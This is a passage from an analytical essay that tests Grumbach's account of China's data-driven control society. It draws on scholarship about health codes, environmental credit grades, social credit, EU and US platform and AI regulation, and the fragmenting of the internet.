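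Even the codes were less integrated than they looked. Provinces used different criteria and did not always accept each other's colours, so a traveller could leave home with a green code and need a new one on arrival. The system also depended on guards checking phones at the entrances to stations, shops and housing estates. It is unclear how well the codes predicted infection, because China used them together with mass testing and lockdowns. The more contagious Omicron variant overwhelmed all three in late 2022.

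The codes worked as a means of controlling movement. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou overrode the algorithm by hand and turned the codes of 1,317 people red, many of them bank customers who wanted to protest about frozen savings. Guards at the doors enforced the false codes as usual. The authorities punished five officials after a public outcry. Most places stopped requiring the codes that December.

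### Grading polluters

Ecological credit is the closest match to Grumbach's subject, since it applies records and rewards to environmental conduct. China has experimented with colour grades for factories since 1999. Under national rules from 2013, local environmental bureaus grade major polluters, normally once a year, using emissions readings, inspection results, penalties and public complaints. The grades run from green for the best companies through blue and yellow to red for the worst. A red company can lose subsidies and face more inspections, and the bureau may advise banks to lend to it cautiously. Jiangsu province has added a black grade and charges its worst performers more for electricity.

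The only government schemes for individuals are local. Lishui, a city in Zhejiang, gives residents points for environmental volunteering, for example, and deducts them for offences such as illegal fishing. High scorers can get easier loans or discounts at tourist sites. A company, Ant, runs a far larger scheme. Since 2016 its game Ant Forest, inside Alipay, has rewarded users for walking or taking the metro, and Ant pays for a tree when a user has collected enough points.

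Jee's results suggest that credit records can improve law enforcement, but the effect she reports is for enforcement in general, not for pollution. The grades also depend on the accuracy of the data behind them. Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond (2018) compared the readings that Chinese coal plants reported with satellite measurements and found that the two disagreed where emissions standards were strictest. There is little independent evidence that the personal schemes make anyone pollute less. An annual grade is also far from the real-time balancing of production and consumption that Grumbach hoped for, though Jiangsu's electricity surcharge is a small step towards it.

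### Aim, law and working practice

Grumbach's claim is a good description of what Chinese leaders want. Yu and Creemers trace a decade of national plans for big data, artificial intelligence and a "digital China", under what Xi Jinping calls "top-down design". The 2023 plan for a digital China includes a "digital ecological civilisation", which is very close to the vision of nature and machines that Grumbach described five years earlier. However, growth and political stability usually take priority over the environment.

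Legal integration is real but incomplete. Beijing has issued rules on algorithms, credit repair and company ratings one at a time, much as Western governments do, and the general social credit law remains unfinished. Identity is the exception, since a common identifier allows records in different systems to be linked to the same person. On 4 December 2026, Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026) reported new rules on a national "distributed digital identity" system, which the group expects to erode what remains of online anonymity.

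His claim is weakest as an account of how administration works. Yu and Creemers warn that studies of China as an authoritarian regime tend to overestimate central coordination and overlook how messy government is in practice. In a Leiden dissertation on social credit, *Trust is good, control is better*, Adam Knight likewise finds that the Party's technological vision often clashed with its implementation. The health codes quickly connected data, companies and officials, but only for one emergency and with a guard at every door. In ordinary times, agencies mostly send each other lists of offenders. Grumbach describes in the present tense a system that China is still trying to build.

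## Is he too accommodating towards China, or too alarmist?

Nobody appears to have published a review of Grumbach's comparison or a reply to it, so the objections here follow from scholars' work on other subjects. Some of that work gives reason to think he is too easy on China, or at least on the kind of power it is building, while some gives reason to think he exaggerates how powerful data is and how unusual China is.

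### "Backward battles"

The first objection is that he treats legal limits as a sign of backwardness. In 2017 Grumbach listed the right to be forgotten among rules that are hard to maintain in the digital era, and wrote that established firms will adapt or disappear "whether we like it or not". He called the rise of platforms largely irreversible and saw no point in building "dikes" against it. He also wrote that platforms sometimes break rules on purpose because they expect the law to change in their favour, while public bodies lose agility because they put so much energy into checking that they act legally. A lawyer would reply that this checking makes public bodies accountable. A writer who sees legality mainly as a burden may overlook the lack of such accountability in China, where courts rarely stop the government.

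Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, gives a different account of why Europe regulates. Her 2023 book *Digital Empires* distinguishes three models. In the American, market-driven model, the government leaves companies mostly free, for the sake of innovation and free speech. In the Chinese, state-driven model, the state uses technology to make the country richer and to keep the Communist Party in control. In the European, rights-driven model, the law protects individuals and democratic institutions against both companies and the state. If she is right, Europe's many regulators serve an overall purpose, and its rules are more than a late reaction to American success.

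The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Digital legislation* supports this reading. It describes the European Union as limiting firms' freedom to increase citizens' freedom. It also contrasts "prudent" regulation, which requires proof that a technology is harmless before anyone uses it, with the American habit of allowing a technology until enough harm has appeared. This account of European regulation fits the principle better than the practice, since a company can launch most apps in Europe without prior approval.

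The right to have search results removed, which Grumbach thought hard to maintain, has lasted. The EU wrote it into its general data protection law, which took effect in 2018, and Google has handled well over a million requests. Since November 2021, Chinese law has given people a right to have companies delete their personal data. This is not the same as removal from search results, but it hardly suggests that such rules are outdated.

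Enforcement of Europe's newer laws is less impressive. The Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. It requires them to assess and reduce the risks their services create, keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data, and it allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and took two years to fine the company €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers. Later in December 2025, the US State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the law, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

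The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its first bans, including one on some forms of social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and duties for the makers of general-purpose models followed in August. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses like recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into products. Bradford (2026) writes in *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial* that even the EU is now reconsidering its attachment to rights-based rules, because it wants growth and fears falling behind.

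Washington has mostly chosen not to regulate. Bradford attributes this to the industry, which has so far avoided binding rules by telling legislators that weakening it would help China. The industry has succeeded in Congress but not in every state. California passed a law on the most powerful AI models in September 2025, and President Trump responded in December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

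The main exception is TikTok. In April 2024 Congress gave its Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 2025 to sell the American service or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. Trump then declined to enforce it for a year, until ByteDance handed the American app's data and algorithm to a joint venture in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15% of it, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The law dealt with who may own a platform rather than what platforms may do to their users.

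So Europe chose its rules deliberately, enforced them slowly and has recently begun to hesitate. In the American case, Congress acted firmly but the president held back. Bradford argues that governments can regulate technology companies but are not always willing to, and this explains the record better than Grumbach's suggestion that the digital era itself makes rules hard to keep. Sam Altman hinted that OpenAI might leave Europe because of its regulations, but he withdrew the threat within days.

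Grumbach has a good reply to part of this objection. His remarks on backward battles are about cities and countries facing mostly American platforms, and they don't defend China. He wanted Europe to have its own companies because regulators have little leverage without them, and the visa bans and the AI Act's delays suggest that he had a point. But he underrated what courts and legislatures could do, and he was too accommodating to platforms in general.

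### Green ends, coercive means

The second part of the criticism concerns his reasons for looking to East Asia. If planetary limits require coordination and control, a government that already has both can present its coercion as a service to the planet.

Yifei Li and Judith Shapiro wrote *China Goes Green* (2020), a book on how the Chinese state handles the environment. In an interview, *Green Transition in China* (Li, Shapiro and Pèlegrin, 2021), Li says they set out to study "authoritarian environmentalism", the idea that a strong government can impose green measures that democracies cannot. After reviewing how policies worked on the ground, they concluded that environmental protection often served authoritarian rule instead, and was becoming a pretext for tighter control at home and more influence abroad.

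Dams are one of their examples. Local officials have long profited from selling hydroelectricity, and now that China has promised carbon neutrality by 2060, they can defend a dam as renewable energy, whatever it does to the river or the people it displaces. In Shanghai, many migrants used to make a living collecting recyclable waste. When the city built a formal recycling system, it hired locals and pushed the migrants out.

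Their example from Beijing is closer to Grumbach's subject. Anyone who wants to hold a sporting event there must calculate how much fuel, energy and water it will use, compare the total with a government carbon quota, and buy credits for any excess. Li worries that the state could give larger quotas to events it likes. He says this is easy to imagine but gives no case of it happening. Still, it shows how the state could use a seemingly neutral calculation to grant or refuse permission.

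Clément (2021), in *Ecological Policy with a Chinese Twist*, goes much further. Nearly everything people do emits carbon, so a government that counts carbon has a reason to look into what they eat and wear and where they travel. She sees this as an opening for phone apps, sensors, social ratings and facial recognition, and warns of "green totalitarianism". Unlike Li, she thinks the leaders may be sincere, and that this makes matters worse, because frightened people act fast and stop weighing evidence. Much of her argument rests on Xi Jinping's speeches. They show what the Party could justify, which is far more than the annual factory grades and small local points schemes it has built.

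Clément also raises a question that Grumbach's 2020 lecture outline leaves open, which is whether people would limit themselves or have limits imposed on them. She takes from the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis the view that ecology means people limiting themselves, which Castoriadis regarded as true freedom. Grumbach hoped for a control society capable of "mastering its own limits". That phrase could describe a society that agrees to fly less or a government that stops certain people from flying, and both may produce the same emissions.

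Shapiro attributes Western admiration for China's green policy to wishful thinking and "a sense that the planet has run out of time". This fits some of Grumbach's writing well, especially where he calls East Asia's position "perhaps promising". But the abstract of *Digital Control and the Earth Ecosystem* mentioned a rising fear of digital authoritarian regimes in 2018, two years before Li and Shapiro's book. *Digital Revolution or Anthropocenic Feedback?*, also from 2018, connects scarcity with flatter hierarchies, which is the opposite of a case for a strong ruler. In *Between Formal Systems and Belief Systems*, he asks for a vision that includes "all stakeholders of a planetary system", whereas most governments think only of their own institutions and citizens.

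That interview also contains an idea that would strengthen Li and Shapiro's case. Grumbach says that political systems keep order at home, "often by externalizing disorder". Li and colleagues describe something very similar in China, which dammed the upper Mekong at the expense of Vietnam and other downstream countries, and exported coal-fired power plants while promising to cut its own emissions. (Xi pledged in September 2021 to build no new ones abroad.) Grumbach states the idea as a general rule and does not apply it to China.

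It would be unfair to say that he endorses coercion, but warning of it does little to prevent it. To answer Li and Shapiro, he would have to say who sets the environmental objectives, who may inspect the data, and what happens to people who refuse. He doesn't do so in his brief texts on East Asia. This part of the criticism still holds as a complaint about a serious omission, because the answers determine whether an integrated green state is tolerable to live in.

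### What data can and cannot control

Li and Shapiro also doubt that this kind of government knows what it is doing, which supports the opposite charge, that Grumbach makes control by data sound too effective. By 2023 he was arguing that whoever controls flows of data eventually controls flows of matter, energy and people. Shapiro describes engineers who designed chambers that burn fuel and release silver iodide into the monsoon clouds, and who planned some 10,000 of them to create a "sky river" over the Tibetan plateau, although people in India need the same rain and many Tibetans object to such interference on religious grounds. Even a state that collects more data every year can become worse informed. Li writes that when knowledge is so centralised, officials often don't know what is happening on the ground, because they ignore ethnic minorities and independent scientists.

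The campaign for clean heating in northern China shows both sides. Clément recounts that local officials, eager to carry out orders from above, destroyed villagers' coal boilers before affordable alternatives were available, and rural families went through a freezing winter. But the smog did lift, and Beijing's average level of fine particles fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to about 30 in 2024. A government can force down a number that is easy to measure if it is willing to make other people suffer for it. In the villages, though, it did so with an order and a demolition crew, and better data might have persuaded the officials to wait.

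The economist Jean Tirole's *Digital dystopia* (2021) explains more precisely when information about people gives power over them. In his theoretical model, an autocracy, a democratic majority or a private platform can steer behaviour by bundling, which means combining political attitudes and ordinary good conduct in one score. If a score covers both unpaid fines and attendance at protests, an employer who sees a low score can't tell which caused it, so people stay away from protests to protect their reputation. A city does something similar if its points scheme penalises residents for petitioning the authorities too persistently as well as for traffic offences. If the score also depends on who a person's friends are, it adds pressure to drop the ones who get into trouble. But both methods work best where social ties are weak and people are politically docile, so the same data would give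 much less control in some societies than in others.

Platforms sometimes have the power that Grumbach attributes to them. Bradford gives the example of Elon Musk, whose company Starlink provides the satellite links that Ukraine's army depends on. Musk withheld coverage for a drone attack on the Russian fleet because he feared escalation, and so a private citizen decided the outcome of a military operation. He had this power because he owned a service that the army could not replace, and he didn't need detailed knowledge of anyone's behaviour to use it.

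The companies are weaker against governments than their size suggests. The six largest American technology firms took in almost 2 trillion dollars in 2024, more than most countries produce, but they cannot complete a merger that the authorities forbid or sell a service that the law prohibits. Bradford concludes that the only sovereignty they have is the freedom to leave. TikTok had about 170 million American users, the kind of popularity that Grumbach thought would protect a platform. That popularity probably helped ByteDance win a year's delay, but ByteDance still lost control of the American service.

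### Borders on the internet

In the 2017 paper, Grumbach also thought it would be hard to split the internet into "partly independent systems" that people elsewhere would struggle to reach. He expected new frontiers to form along dimensions other than geography. This is the clearest of his predictions that can now be checked, and it has proved largely wrong.

China had already shown that a state could control its internet. Russia followed, although its internet was free at first. The book *Digital Authoritarianism in the Making* traces how state control came to dominate it between the early 2010s and the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A 2019 law required Russian operators to install equipment that lets the regulator filter traffic. The government blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in March 2022, moved to block WhatsApp entirely in February 2026, and promotes a state-backed messenger,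 Max, in its place. According to *Digital sovereignty in China, Russia and India*, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional alliance, helped spread China's idea of digital sovereignty to other members, most notably Russia.

Democracies have drawn borders on the internet too. India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese troops in the Himalayas, and TikTok lost some 200 million users there. Europe's highest court ruled in 2019 that Google has to remove "forgotten" pages only from the versions of its search engine meant for EU countries, so search results now depend on the user's location. In *Digital Authoritarianism*, G'sell (2025) lists information control, mass surveillance, and a fragmented and isolated internet as the three pillars of digital authoritarianism, but stresses that such practices also occur outside authoritarian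 regimes.

In Grumbach's defence, he wrote of "partly independent" systems, which describes the present situation rather well. Nobody has achieved a complete split. Many Russians get round the blocks with virtual private networks, which disguise where a user is connecting from. Bradford expects technological separation to remain partial, because chip-making and other supply chains are too entangled for any country to have full sovereignty.

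He seems to have gone wrong by focusing on data, which cross borders easily, and paying less attention to the things around them that are tied to a country, such as app stores and telecoms operators. An app store has a legal address and a telecoms operator needs a licence, so a government can give orders to either. This counts heavily against his picture of states losing territory to platforms. But that control is also a reason to worry about states, and he was, if anything, too calm about what they would learn to do.

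### How different is China?

The last objection is that Grumbach exaggerates the difference between China and everyone else. In the abstract of *Orwell That Ends Well*, Kevin Werbach (2020), who teaches legal studies at the Wharton School, says that Europeans and Americans disagree about almost everything digital but agree that they don't want to end up like China. He calls the picture of social credit behind this fear at best incomplete. He regards the system as the world's most advanced prototype of algorithmic regulation, and as an attempt to restrain algorithmic control as well as extend it. On this view, China is working on a problem that other countries will also have, and they should study its answer.

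"Most advanced" is hard to accept as a description of the social credit system, since officials still type in many of the records and agencies mostly exchange lists. The claim about restraint is more interesting. China's 2022 rules letting users switch off recommendations support it, though they are not part of social credit.

Stefan Brehm and Nicholas Loubere made a darker version of the argument in January 2018, in The Conversation's *China’s dystopian social credit system is a harbinger of the global age*. They think social credit belongs to a worldwide trend of using data to control society. The American lender Affirm searched social networks, among other sources, to judge whether borrowers would repay. Lenddo, based in Hong Kong, told debtors' Facebook friends when they missed an instalment. The New York Post obtained and published named teachers' performance ratings, produced by a secret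 algorithm. They add that 45 million Americans have no credit score, disproportionately in minority groups and poor neighbourhoods, so relying on scores tends to harden existing inequalities. Mac Síthigh and Siems, in *The Chinese Social Credit System*, also treat social credit as part of a wider spread of ratings that includes eBay, Uber and Airbnb.

These arguments are stronger against Western newspapers than against Grumbach, and on this point the charge of alarmism mostly fails. He developed his idea of government by algorithm from Uber and Waze, and he expects a control society everywhere. He contrasts China and the West by how far the state connects its systems, and an American lender reading Facebook pages is not evidence about that.

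China and the West still differ greatly in their safeguards against abuse. Daum, in *Untrustworthy*, accepts that many of the problems are global, but replies that China lacks independent courts to check the police, and free media and a healthy civil society to expose abuses.

A Dutch scandal shows that democratic checks can work, though slowly. The tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model that counted foreign nationality against them. Many fell deep into debt. The highest administrative court sided with the tax authority until 2019, but journalists and members of parliament eventually forced the facts into the open, and the government resigned in January 2021. The officials in Zhengzhou who turned bank customers' health codes red were punished within weeks, but by their own superiors, and no parliament or court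 could have made those superiors act if they had preferred to do nothing.

Grumbach's contrast between integrated and sector-by-sector government leaves out checks of this kind. He could add them and keep everything he says about integration, but he could then no longer put China and Japan in the same group.
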